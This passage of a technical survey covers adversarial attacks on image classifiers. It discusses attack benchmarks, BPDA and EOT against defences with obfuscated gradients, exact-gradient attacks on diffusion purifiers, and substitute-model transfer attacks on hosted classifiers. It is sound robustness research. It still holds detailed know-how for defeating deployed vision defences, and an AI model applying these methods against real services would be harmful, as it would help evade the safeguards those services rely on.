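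*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the benchmark, attributes the 90.9 to AdvLib. The detailed results don't support this, because AdvLib's ℓ₁ scores on the five models average about 81.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 97.0 under ℓ∞ and 95.9 under ℓ₂, while the original code scored 39.1 and 36.2. The loss may explain part of the gap, since the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, but nobody swapped the losses while keeping the rest of the code the same. On CIFAR-10, the original scored slightly higher than AdvLib under ℓ∞ (97.5 against about 96), so the loss would have to matter far more on ImageNet to explain the gap there.

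Implementation details also affect how attacks compare. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, although one backward pass could give the gradient of their difference. They can therefore take fewer steps when the number of passes is limited. Other implementations fail outright, such as Foolbox's ℓ₀ version of FMN, which crashes during the projection.

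### Do normalised gradients and shrinking steps explain the ranking?

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise separate its length from the step size, and that none of the first-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. They conclude that reducing the step size during a run helps an attack find better solutions.

The top-scoring attacks share this pattern, but so do some weaker ones. ART's Auto-PGD normalises its gradients and shrinks its steps but has one of the lowest ℓ₁ scores. The fast gradient sign method also discards the gradient's length, yet it scored only 62.9 under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. Conversely, the basic iterative method uses a fixed step size, but Foolbox's version scored 94.6 under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and 98.0 on ImageNet, only 3.0 and 1.2 points below the leaders.

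To measure the effect of one feature, a researcher has to change only that feature and keep the rest of the attack fixed. The σ-zero paper did this for gradient normalisation and found that normalisation speeds up convergence. For step size, the closest evidence is Croce and Hein's comparison of Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, with the best fixed-step alternative. Auto-PGD was only slightly stronger on average. Both features probably help, but the effect of adapting the step size is much smaller than the gaps between some implementations of the same attack.

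### Combining minimum-norm attacks

No attack in AttackBench has an overall score of 100, so even the highest-scoring attacks miss the best known perturbation on some images. Scionis and colleagues, several of whom also worked on AttackBench, criticise the benchmark for testing each attack in isolation, because a weaker attack may still be useful if it succeeds where the others fail. They also criticise it for giving every attack the same number of passes, because some attacks stop improving after 100 or 200.

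They also introduce APGD_min, which gives Auto-PGD a changing radius like FMN's. The initial radius is a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. In the three-class example, an ℓ∞ change of size ε lowers the margin by up to 5ε, so the estimate is 0.30/5 = 0.06. This is slightly too small because it ignores the limit on x₂. The radius then shrinks towards the smallest successful perturbation after a success and grows after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. The attack needs only one run, whereas a search over ε needs several.

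Scionis and colleagues build a combination of attacks by repeatedly adding passes to whichever attack improves the average score most per extra pass. They chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. At 12,000 passes per image, σ-zero received 71% of the passes under ℓ₀, and APGD_min received 75% under ℓ₁ and 63% under ℓ∞. DDN, the ℓ₂ winner in AttackBench, was available but received none. The best single attack can be redundant in a combination if other attacks find equally small perturbations.

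The combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's score on all 13 test models under ℓ₁, 12 under ℓ₂ and 10 under ℓ∞. Their average lead was about 2.4 points under ℓ₂ but only 0.3 under ℓ∞. The comparison favours the combinations in two ways. The reference curve comes from their own pool of attacks, which does not include AutoAttack. AutoAttack also gives only one point of the curve per budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

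## Surrogates for models without usable gradients

Attackers use surrogates in two situations. Some can't look inside the attacked model, so they have to optimise on another one. Others, the subject of this section, have the model's code and weights but can't get useful gradients from it. This second group is much better placed, because they can still run the real model at every step and need to replace only the part that makes the gradients unusable.

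### Four ways a gradient can fail

| Problem | Example | What the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | rounding | the output jumps between levels, with no slope at the jumps and a slope of zero between them |
| Zero gradient | saturated softmax, as in defensive distillation | a slope exists but is too small for the computer to store |
| Noisy gradient | k-winners-take-all | the slope changes erratically from one point to the next |
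| Random model | random input transformations | every pass through the model gives a different gradient |

Software may return a gradient of zero for both saturation and rounding. An attacker can get around a saturated softmax by using the logits, but rounding has no nonzero gradient to recover. The k-winners-take-all defence is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same gradient. But that gradient is valid only very close to the input, because a small step changes which outputs each layer keeps. With random transformations, a gradient can be accurate for the transformation just drawn and wrong for the next one.

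In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design inevitably causes such problems. They also developed or adapted the standard ways around these problems.

### Backward-pass differentiable approximation

Suppose a defence applies a component T to the input and passes T(x) to a classifier. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

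∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ ∇L(T(x))

where ∇L(T(x)) is the gradient at the classifier's own input and J is the Jacobian of T. If T rounds each value to a grid, J is zero almost everywhere and cancels the classifier's gradient, however informative that gradient is.

With backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker computes T(x) exactly on the forward pass but replaces J on the backward pass with the Jacobian of a smooth function similar to T. Rounding changes each value only slightly, so the attacker can use the identity function. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the attacker's gradient is ∇L(T(x)).

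Suppose the three-class model from earlier sections first rounds each input value to the nearest multiple of 0.05. The starting point, budget and step size stay the same.

| Step | Iterate | After rounding | Margin | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0.50, 0.95) | (0.50, 0.95) | 0.30 | A |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.99) | (0.45, 1.00) | 0.05 | A |
| 2 | (0.42, 1.00) | (0.40, 1.00) | −0.10 | B |

An attack that used the true gradient would never move from its starting point. With BPDA, the attack succeeds in two steps, as it did without the defence. The attacker has to keep the unrounded iterate between steps so that small steps aren't lost, as with rounding to whole colour levels.

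Attacking the bare classifier without the rounding and submitting the result to the defended model is simpler than BPDA, but it can fail. DeepFool would stop at about (0.431, 0.996), on the boundary with B. The defended model rounds this to (0.45, 1.00), where the margin is 0.05, and still outputs A. An attacker using BPDA would see this on the forward pass and continue. Athalye and colleagues similarly found that, on real defences, using the smooth function on both passes was many times less effective than BPDA against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

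The identity can't stand in for a component whose output has more values than its input, such as thermometer encoding. This encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, each digit shows whether the value exceeds a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As a stand-in, Athalye and colleagues used the amount by which the value exceeds each threshold, or zero if it doesn't. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under an earlier attack designed for this encoding.

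### Expectation over transformation

If the model is random, the attacker can minimise the average loss over its random choices. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), to make adversarial examples that still work when the angle or viewpoint changes. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws N transformations t₁, …, t_N and computes

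(1/N) Σₙ ∇ₓL(tₙ(x))

The random error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Suppose one entry of the gradient varies between samples along a bell curve, with a standard deviation five times its mean. A single sample then gives the wrong sign 42% of the time. The rate falls to 26% with 10 samples and 2% with 100. Sign steps are sensitive to such errors because a wrong sign moves the value by the full step in the wrong direction.

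The attacker should draw new transformations at every step. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers tested it with an attack on a small fixed set of these patterns. Under that attack, the model kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. The designers dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. With EOT they reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

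Attacking some defences requires both methods. Image quilting, for instance, rebuilds an image from patches of clean images through a random, non-differentiable process. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging BPDA gradients over the randomness.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all of which had been presented as robust to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They count six of these as completely broken, with between 0% and 9% accuracy left, and one as partly broken, with 55% left. The other two, which were as robust as claimed, both used adversarial training.

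### k-winners-take-all and random transformations

Averaging also helps against a deterministic model with noisy gradients. The attacker adds random noise η to the input and minimises the average of L(x + η), a blurred version of the loss. Too little noise leaves the loss erratic, while too much blurs away the slopes that lead to an error.

Pintor and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 67% to 9% by combining this averaging with more steps and returning the best point. They used 2,000 noisy copies of the image and a standard deviation of 8/255. This took a lot of computation, since even the original 50 steps would need 100,000 gradient computations per image. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered robust accuracy to 28% without averaging, so a better ordinary attack could achieve about two thirds of the reduction.

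For the defence with random affine transformations, such as shifts and rotations, the same three changes lowered robust accuracy from 32% to 0%. The original attack took only ten steps. Auto-PGD without averaging lowered robust accuracy to 12%, so averaging again explains only part of the difference.

### JPEG compression

JPEG compression rounds the frequency coefficients in each block of an image, which removes much of the fine detail. Das and colleagues proposed it as a defence in 2018. Pintor and colleagues tested it together with a reverse sigmoid layer, which makes the gradients at the model's output misleading.

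| Attack | How it handles the defence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | attacks it directly, without usable gradients | 85% |
| DeepFool | ignores the compression | 74% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | attacks the undefended model | 70% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | attacks the undefended model | 51% |
| PGD with BPDA | includes the compression and the extra layer | 1% |

These figures come from the paper's main table, where the last one is 0.01. The text gives it as 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images, so 1% must be right. The appendix gives 85%, not 74%, for DeepFool.

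BPDA accounts for only part of the fall from 74% to 1%. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses a class boundary, so compression can easily undo its success, whereas the final attack optimised for confident errors. But Auto-PGD also keeps lowering the loss after its first success, and the figure was still 51% when that attack didn't take the defence into account.

### When a stand-in is good enough

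A good stand-in must predict how the component's output changes, which is not the same as predicting the output. To a first approximation, a step v changes the loss by

∇L(T(x)) · (T(x + v) − T(x))

An attacker who uses the identity assumes that the bracket equals v. For rounding, this is wrong for most tiny steps but roughly right for moves much longer than the grid spacing. If a component removed every small perturbation perfectly, the bracket would be zero and the attacker would make no progress, even though the component's output would always be close to its input and the identity would therefore seem to match it well. No attack could beat such a component, but real ones let some changes through, and an attacker can't tell which ones from the identity.

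The stand-in can be imprecise as long as its steps lower the true loss on average. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly off. The attacker can check a stand-in by taking a step and comparing the predicted fall in the loss with the actual fall on the real model.

An attacker who drops the component T computes the classifier's gradient at x, although the classifier will receive T(x), and tracks a loss that the defended model never computes. Against JPEG, such an attack can use its whole perturbation budget on fine detail that the compression then removes. The loss would still fall smoothly, so the attack would appear to succeed until the attacker tested the result on the defended model.

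### Replacing or guiding the whole model

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests such as "is x₁ greater than 0.45?". Its output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Replacing a single component would not fix this, so the attacker needs a surrogate for the whole tree.

One option is to soften every test. Suppose a tree outputs A if x₁ exceeds 0.45 and B otherwise. The attacker can replace the sharp test with

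p_A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x₁ − 0.45)/τ))

where τ sets the width of the transition. At x₁ = 0.50 and τ = 0.02, p_A is 0.92 and its slope is about 3.5, so the attacker learns that lowering x₁ helps. At τ = 0.002, the slope falls to about 7 billionths, and the softened tree is nearly as flat as the real one. A very large τ causes the opposite problem, because the softened tree mixes branches that the real tree keeps apart. The attacker should therefore check every candidate on the real tree.

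For a single decision tree, an attacker can find the exact minimum perturbation without gradients. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region, so the attacker can calculate the distance from x to every leaf with a wrong class and choose the nearest. A forest combines the votes of many trees, and there can be far too many combinations of leaves to check one by one. Softened tests, random search or a neural network trained to imitate the forest are then more practical.

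A surrogate can also guide an attack on a model whose gradients exist but are misleading. *Guidance Through Surrogate* studies adversarial training with label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly uncertain of the right answer, as a possible cause of gradient masking. It proposes the guided projected gradient attack (G-PGA), whose "match and deceive" loss uses a surrogate to steer the search away from local minima. The paper presents G-PGA as a way to avoid many restarts and steps, and to diagnose masked gradients. This guidance can help only if the surrogate's loss falls in directions that also work on the attacked model.

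### Purification by diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To clean an input, a purification defence adds enough noise to mask the attacker's perturbation, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure, takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10.

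Each step is differentiable, so an exact gradient exists, but computing it takes a lot of memory and time. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every pass through a large network, and these can exceed a graphics card's memory. The defence is also random, so the attacker needs EOT, which repeats the whole calculation for each sample.

Evaluators therefore approximated the gradient. The original DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used a surrogate process with few enough denoising steps to differentiate directly. Others treated the whole purifier as the identity function, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes.

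The identity had worked as a stand-in against an older purifier, PixelDefend, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. PixelDefend looks for a more probable image within a small distance of the input, so it can't change the image much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that simple filters and JPEG stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers change the structure of an image even when nobody has attacked it. A learned stand-in has not solved the problem either. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used a neural network as the stand-in left a diffusion defence with 69% accuracy.

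Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use enough to make computing the exact gradient practical. The attacker stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the step's intermediate values when the backward pass reaches it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used this method to lower DiffPure's robust accuracy to 55.96%. The robust accuracy of GDMP, a related defence that uses the input image to guide the denoising, fell from a claimed 90.10% to 40.97%.

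*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) compared three kinds of gradient on DiffPure. Each attack used PGD with 20 EOT samples on 510 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255.

| Gradient | Robust accuracy, one purification | Robust accuracy, 50 purifications combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identity stand-in | 80.4% | 86.1% |
| Shortened surrogate process | 50.4% | 50.6% |
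| Exact | 43.5% | 41.8% |

In the identity test, accuracy with 50 purifications was 94% without an attack, so the identity attack reduced accuracy only slightly. The shortened process came much closer to the exact gradient. But accuracy before that attack was only 87%, which Du and colleagues attribute to the shorter denoising, so the two results aren't fully comparable. The adjoint method saved memory but took 23 minutes per image, compared with about 18 for the exact gradient and 4 for the shortened process.

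### When the exact gradient is no help

Du and colleagues also tested a purifier that moves an image towards lower values of an energy, a score computed by a network. It takes 1,500 small steps of the form

x′ = x − (η²/2)∇U(x) + noise

where U is the energy and η sets the step size. The derivative of this step depends on the second derivative of U. If the network uses Leaky ReLU, a function made of two straight lines, the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The exact derivative of each step is then the identity, so an attack with exact gradients is the same as BPDA.

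To get a more useful gradient, Du and colleagues trained a version of the purifier with a smooth activation function. Its robust accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under attack with exact gradients. This is strong evidence that the smooth version isn't robust, but the original purifier is a different model, and its accuracy under BPDA was still 53.5%. An attacker could try running the original purifier on the forward pass and using smooth activations on the backward pass, which is BPDA with a better stand-in.

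### Errors in the gradient and in the count

Even attacks said to use exact gradients could compute them incorrectly. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found problems in every earlier implementation they examined. Some used too few EOT samples, which made the gradient noisy. Rounding could also make the backward pass call the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. For purifiers that use the input as guidance, earlier code omitted the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance.

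They first kept the common test, which purifies the final image once, and corrected only the gradients. In this test, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in earlier work. They then changed how they counted errors. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using a larger classifier than Du and colleagues did.

| Gradient | Attack succeeds if any of ten purifications leads to an error | Attack succeeds if the majority vote of ten is wrong |
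|---|---|---|
| Identity stand-in | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |

The exact gradient lowers robust accuracy under both rules, by 16 and 33 points. The choice of rule affects the result about as much. The first rule suits an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, and the second suits a defender who purifies every image ten times and takes a vote. A figure such as 17% is therefore not comparable with the original 70.64%, which came from a single purification.

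MimicDiffusion, a more extreme case, generates the purified image entirely from noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no meaningful gradient. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy. With the missing gradients restored and 128 purifications per image, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% when any misclassified purification counted as a failure, and 25.78% by majority vote. A majority vote is usually harder to fool than a single purification, so the stricter count can't explain most of the drop.

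Researchers disagree about whether to average gradients for these defences. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that a global average gives misleading gradients, and they concentrate the attack on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with their corrected gradients and concluded that it had no advantage. By majority vote, it did about as well as the standard attack on DiffPure and clearly worse on GDMP. But when a single error counted as a success, it lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but a gap of 18 images out of 256 is larger than chance would usually produce. Selective attacks may still be useful to an attacker who needs only one success.

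Some evaluations still use approximate gradients because exact ones take too much computation. *NADD* (2026) uses a surrogate process, and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with eight EOT samples and 20 steps. Given the results on images, both evaluations may overstate robustness.

By contrast, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) differentiates exactly through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG. It also ran a longer attack on 20 web pages, with an added Auto-PGD restart. One purifier lost a further 2.5 points of accuracy and another lost a further 15, so the original run had been too short even with exact gradients.

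## Surrogates for models the attacker cannot inspect

Many models are available only as a service. Users submit an image and get back a label or a description, but they can't see the code or weights. An attacker can't compute any part of such a model's gradient, so they can't replace just one component, as BPDA does. They need a surrogate for the whole model, and the attack works only if it transfers, meaning that an example optimised on the surrogate also fools the attacked model.

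### Where the surrogate comes from

The simplest surrogate is a public model for the same task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried this with five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They optimised untargeted examples on each network and tested them on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the examples transferred, depending on the pair of networks. Using a surrogate with a similar architecture gave little advantage. ResNet-50 misclassified 83% of the examples from VGG-16, compared with 82% and 79% from the two deeper ResNets.

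An attacker without a suitable public model can train a surrogate on the attacked model's own answers, as Biggio and colleagues did for their PDF detector in 2013. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, found a way to do this with very few images. They call the result a substitute and train it as follows:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
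2. Ask the attacked model for the label of each input.
3. Train a network F on the labelled inputs.
4. For each input x with label y, create a new input x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)), where F_y is the substitute's output for class y and λ is a step size.
5. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 2.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. Step 4 places the new inputs along directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because more labels are most useful there. When Papernot and colleagues instead queried points chosen with Gaussian noise, the substitute failed to learn. To save queries, the attacker can extend only a random subset of the inputs in later rounds. Three normal rounds followed by three that each add 400 inputs give a total of 2,000 instead of 6,400.

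One test of the method targeted a digit classifier from MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically on its customers' data. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. A substitute trained starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad was only 67.00% accurate, yet 78.72% of the single-step adversarial examples made with it fooled MetaMind's classifier at ε = 0.3. Starting from 150 MNIST images instead, the substitute was 81.20% accurate and 84.24% of its examples fooled the classifier. Simpler substitutes based on logistic regression produced examples that fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94%. A substitute can therefore be a poor classifier and still provide useful gradients. The attack also gets around defences that only mask gradients, because it never uses the attacked model's gradients.

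Results from Papernot and colleagues suggest that the substitute's architecture matters for transfer, although they conclude that it has little effect. Across nine architectures, the share of examples that transferred ranged from 43% to 76%, and the best architecture was a copy of the attacked model's.

A surrogate can also be trained specifically for transfer. In the Meta-Transfer Attack, which Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced, the attacker starts with one or more ordinary models F₁, …, F_N and trains a new network M with weights θ to

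maximise over θ: the average over training images of Σᵢ J(Fᵢ(A(M, x, y)), y)

Here A(M, x, y) is the example that an attack on M produces, and J is the ordinary training loss. In each round, the attacker attacks M, feeds the resulting example to the ordinary models, and adjusts M's weights θ to raise those models' loss. The objective does not reward M for classifying anything correctly. A sign step would block the training because its derivative with respect to θ is zero, so Qin and colleagues use a smooth replacement during training. After training, the attacker can run ordinary PGD on M.

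### The first-order theory of transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a simple estimate of how much a surrogate is worth. Let g be the gradient of the attacked model's training loss J at the original input, and ĝ the surrogate's gradient there. An untargeted attacker wants to raise J. With an ℓ₂ budget and a roughly linear loss, the best perturbation for the surrogate is

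δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂

To first order, this perturbation changes the attacked model's loss by

ΔJ ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ = ε · Σ gᵢĝᵢ / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access, φ is zero and the gain is ε‖g‖₂. If ε = 0.5, the attacked model's gradient has length 2 and the cosine is 0.3, the loss rises by 0.3, compared with 1.0 for an attacker with full access. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. If the cosine is negative, the attack makes the attacked model more confident in the right answer.

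In the three-class example, the margin was 0.30 and its gradient was (3, −2), so an attacker with full access needed an ℓ₂ perturbation of about 0.083. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (3, 1). The cosine between the two gradients is 0.61, so the attacker has to move 0.083/0.61 ≈ 0.136 in the surrogate's direction before the model outputs B.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the corresponding ratio is

Σ gᵢ · sign(ĝᵢ) / Σ |gᵢ|

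If the two gradients agree in sign on values that account for 65% of Σ|gᵢ|, the attacker gets 0.65 − 0.35 = 30% of the gain that full access would give.

Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of large ImageNet networks and described the gradients as almost orthogonal. These gradients are still 4 to 16 times better aligned than chance, since two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. At a cosine of 0.02, a transfer attack would need a perturbation 50 times as large as an attack with full access. This fits loosely with the experiments, where changes of about 1.3 colour levels (root mean square, out of 255) fooled the network they were computed on, while the examples that transferred well had changes of about 23 levels.

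The estimate's assumption that full access is the best case holds only to first order. If the attacked model's gradients are masked or its loss has many poor local minima, a smooth surrogate can lead the attacker to a better point than the model's own gradient would.

### What makes a good surrogate

The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify: the size of the attacked model's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. The third is how much the surrogate's loss depends on its training data, which they measure as the variance of the loss at a given point across surrogates trained on different samples. Suppose four retrained surrogates of one type give losses of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 at a point, and four of another type give 0.1, 0.2, 1.8 and 1.9. Both averages are 1.0, but the variances are 0.005 and 0.725. An attack optimised on a surrogate of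 the second type mostly exploits quirks of that surrogate's training data, which the attacked model is unlikely to share.

To test the theory, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines. They used six learning algorithms, including support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests, and trained a simple and a complex version of each. The attacked model and the surrogate were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each. For each of the five algorithms that can be attacked with gradients, the simple version was the better surrogate on average, and the complex version was easier to attack when the attacker had full access to the model. Training the surrogates on a fifth of the data hardly reduced transfer. When the gradients of the surrogate and the attacked model were better aligned, their perturbations also tended to be more similar and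 attacks tended to transfer more successfully.

The main results held for Android malware, except that random forests were much harder to fool than they were on digits. On digits, an ℓ₂ attack changes nearly every pixel, and some trees had thresholds very close to black. In one tree, raising a pixel from 0 to 0.028 crossed a threshold of 0.002. The malware attack could change at most 30 features, which rarely affected all the trees.

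These were two-class problems and small models, but similar advice seems to hold for ImageNet. Adversarial training tends to make a network's loss smoother. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples from adversarially trained surrogates transferred better than those from ordinary surrogates, in a test with 2,000 images and a large perturbation budget of 16/255. Adversarially trained models resisted examples from ordinary surrogates but were surprisingly vulnerable to examples from other adversarially trained models.

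An attacker can rarely apply the theory directly, because measuring the alignment requires the attacked model's gradient. The practical alternative is to choose a smooth surrogate.

### How the algorithm changes

In a transfer attack, the attacker should aim for an error that the surrogate makes confidently, because minimal errors often fail on other models. When Liu and colleagues kept the changes to between 1.2 and 1.6 colour levels on average, the network used to make the examples misclassified all of them, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% correctly. Transfer attacks therefore usually use the largest change allowed and keep lowering the loss after the surrogate first misclassifies the example.

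Momentum helps too, because it combines the current gradient with earlier ones, so the direction depends less on any single iterate. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) also attributes the benefit to more stable gradients. In Qin and colleagues' tests on eight CIFAR-10 models, momentum raised PGD's average success rate from 59.2% to 83.5%.

Varying the input works similarly. The attacker randomly resizes, pads or shifts the image before each gradient computation. This is the same operation as EOT, although the attacked model need not be random. A perturbation that works on the surrogate only when every pixel is exactly in place will fail on most of the altered copies, so the attack is less likely to settle on it.

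The table gives success rates from Qin and colleagues for untargeted attacks that used Inception-v3 as the only surrogate or, for the meta-surrogate, as the only source model. Each attack took ten steps at ε = 15/255.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | A defended Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with input variation | 35.2% | 22.3% | 5.1% |
| PGD with momentum | 38.1% | 29.6% | 9.1% |
| PGD with both | 61.7% | 48.0% | 13.6% |
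| PGD on a meta-surrogate | 90.9% | 74.1% | 67.7% |

Momentum and input variation complement each other. The meta-surrogate did far better still, but not with every source model. When Inception-ResNet-v2 was the source, the meta-surrogate succeeded on 44.7% of images against Inception-v3, compared with 64.7% for momentum and input variation applied directly to the source model. Qin and colleagues call such results slightly worse, which understates a 20-point gap. Changing the meta-surrogate's architecture raised its success rate to 64.3%, still well below the 78.2% of the best existing attack in the comparison.

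Input variation doesn't always help either. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) approximates the effect of using shifted copies of the image by blurring the gradient. Combined with momentum, random resizing and four undefended surrogates, this method fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average. But in Qin and colleagues' tests on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, the shift method alone succeeded on 46% to 58% of images, compared with 63% to 68% for plain PGD. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so blurring may remove too much detail from the gradient.

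### Why more steps can hurt

Running the attack for more steps lowers the loss on the surrogate, but not necessarily on the attacked model. Early steps tend to exploit weaknesses that the models share, while later steps rely more on quirks of the surrogate, much as a network trained for too long starts to memorise its training data.

Liu and colleagues compared a 100-step attack with a single gradient step of about the same size. The 100-step attack was stronger on the surrogates, leaving an average accuracy of 0%, compared with 3% for the single step. It was slightly weaker on the other networks, where it left 20% compared with 18%. The gap was largest when GoogLeNet was the surrogate.

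A high success rate on the surrogate is weak evidence that an attack will transfer to other models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tested PGD on ALBEF, a model that matches images with captions. The attack succeeded 94.78% of the time on ALBEF but only 22% to 34% of the time on three related models.

More attack steps can also improve transfer. They clearly did on Qin and colleagues' meta-surrogate, probably because its training had already penalised perturbations that worked only on M. An attacker can also limit overfitting by testing the example on models not used to make it. *SCOOTER* (2025) includes an attack that optimises on one group of models and uses a second group to decide when to stop and how small a budget each image needs.

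### Averaging over several surrogates

An example that fools several models at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. A simplified calculation illustrates the benefit. Suppose all the models' gradients have length 1, every pair has a cosine of a, and each gradient consists of a part common to all the models and a part of its own, perpendicular to the rest. The average gradient of m surrogates then has a cosine with the attacked model's gradient of

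a / √(a + (1 − a)/m)

because averaging shrinks the parts that the surrogates don't share.

| Surrogates | Cosine if a = 0.3 | Cosine if a = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| no limit | 0.55 | 0.14 |

In the earlier example with ε = 0.5 and a gradient of length 2, four surrogates would raise the gain from 0.30 to 0.44. Further surrogates help less and less when a is large, but the gain keeps growing for much longer when a is small, as it is between the ImageNet networks. Models in the same family have related gradients, so several ResNets help less than the same number of unrelated models.

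For a target class yₜ, Liu and colleagues minimise

−log Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(x′)

where pᵢ is surrogate i's probability for the target class and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. This loss can neglect a surrogate that resists the attack. If two equally weighted surrogates give the target class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the average is already 0.455, and the attacker can raise it most quickly through the first surrogate. Averaging the separate losses −log pᵢ puts much more weight on the second. Many later attacks average the logits instead, which stops one saturated softmax from dominating.

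Each additional surrogate takes more time and memory. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reduces both by using only some of the surrogates at each step and changing the selection during the run. With two of four surrogates per step, the average success rate over eight attacked models was 44.4%, compared with 45.2% with all four. Time fell from 5.4 to 3.1 minutes and memory from 18.4 to 11.2 gigabytes. Always using the same three surrogates gave only 40.6%, so the variety of surrogates over the run seems to matter more than the number used at each step.

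### Targeted attacks transfer much less

Making an unknown model misclassify an input is far easier than making it output a particular wrong class. The table combines Liu and colleagues' results for their five networks. In the last column, the surrogates are the four networks not under attack.

| Attack | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: the attacked model is wrong | 61–95% | 94–100% |
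| Targeted: the attacked model outputs the target class | 0–5% | 11–46% |

The untargeted examples in the last column needed smaller changes than those from one surrogate, about 17 colour levels on average compared with 23. The targeted examples changed by about 30 levels in both columns.

The same direction often moves an image away from its correct class on several models, but the models often give it different wrong labels. When Liu and colleagues examined adversarial examples generated on VGG-16 that fooled two networks at once, the two gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases. They also moved one image along VGG-16's gradient and at right angles to it, and recorded each network's label across the resulting plane. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels. A single gradient step can only move the image along one line, so it is very unlikely to reach a chosen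 class, even on the surrogate.

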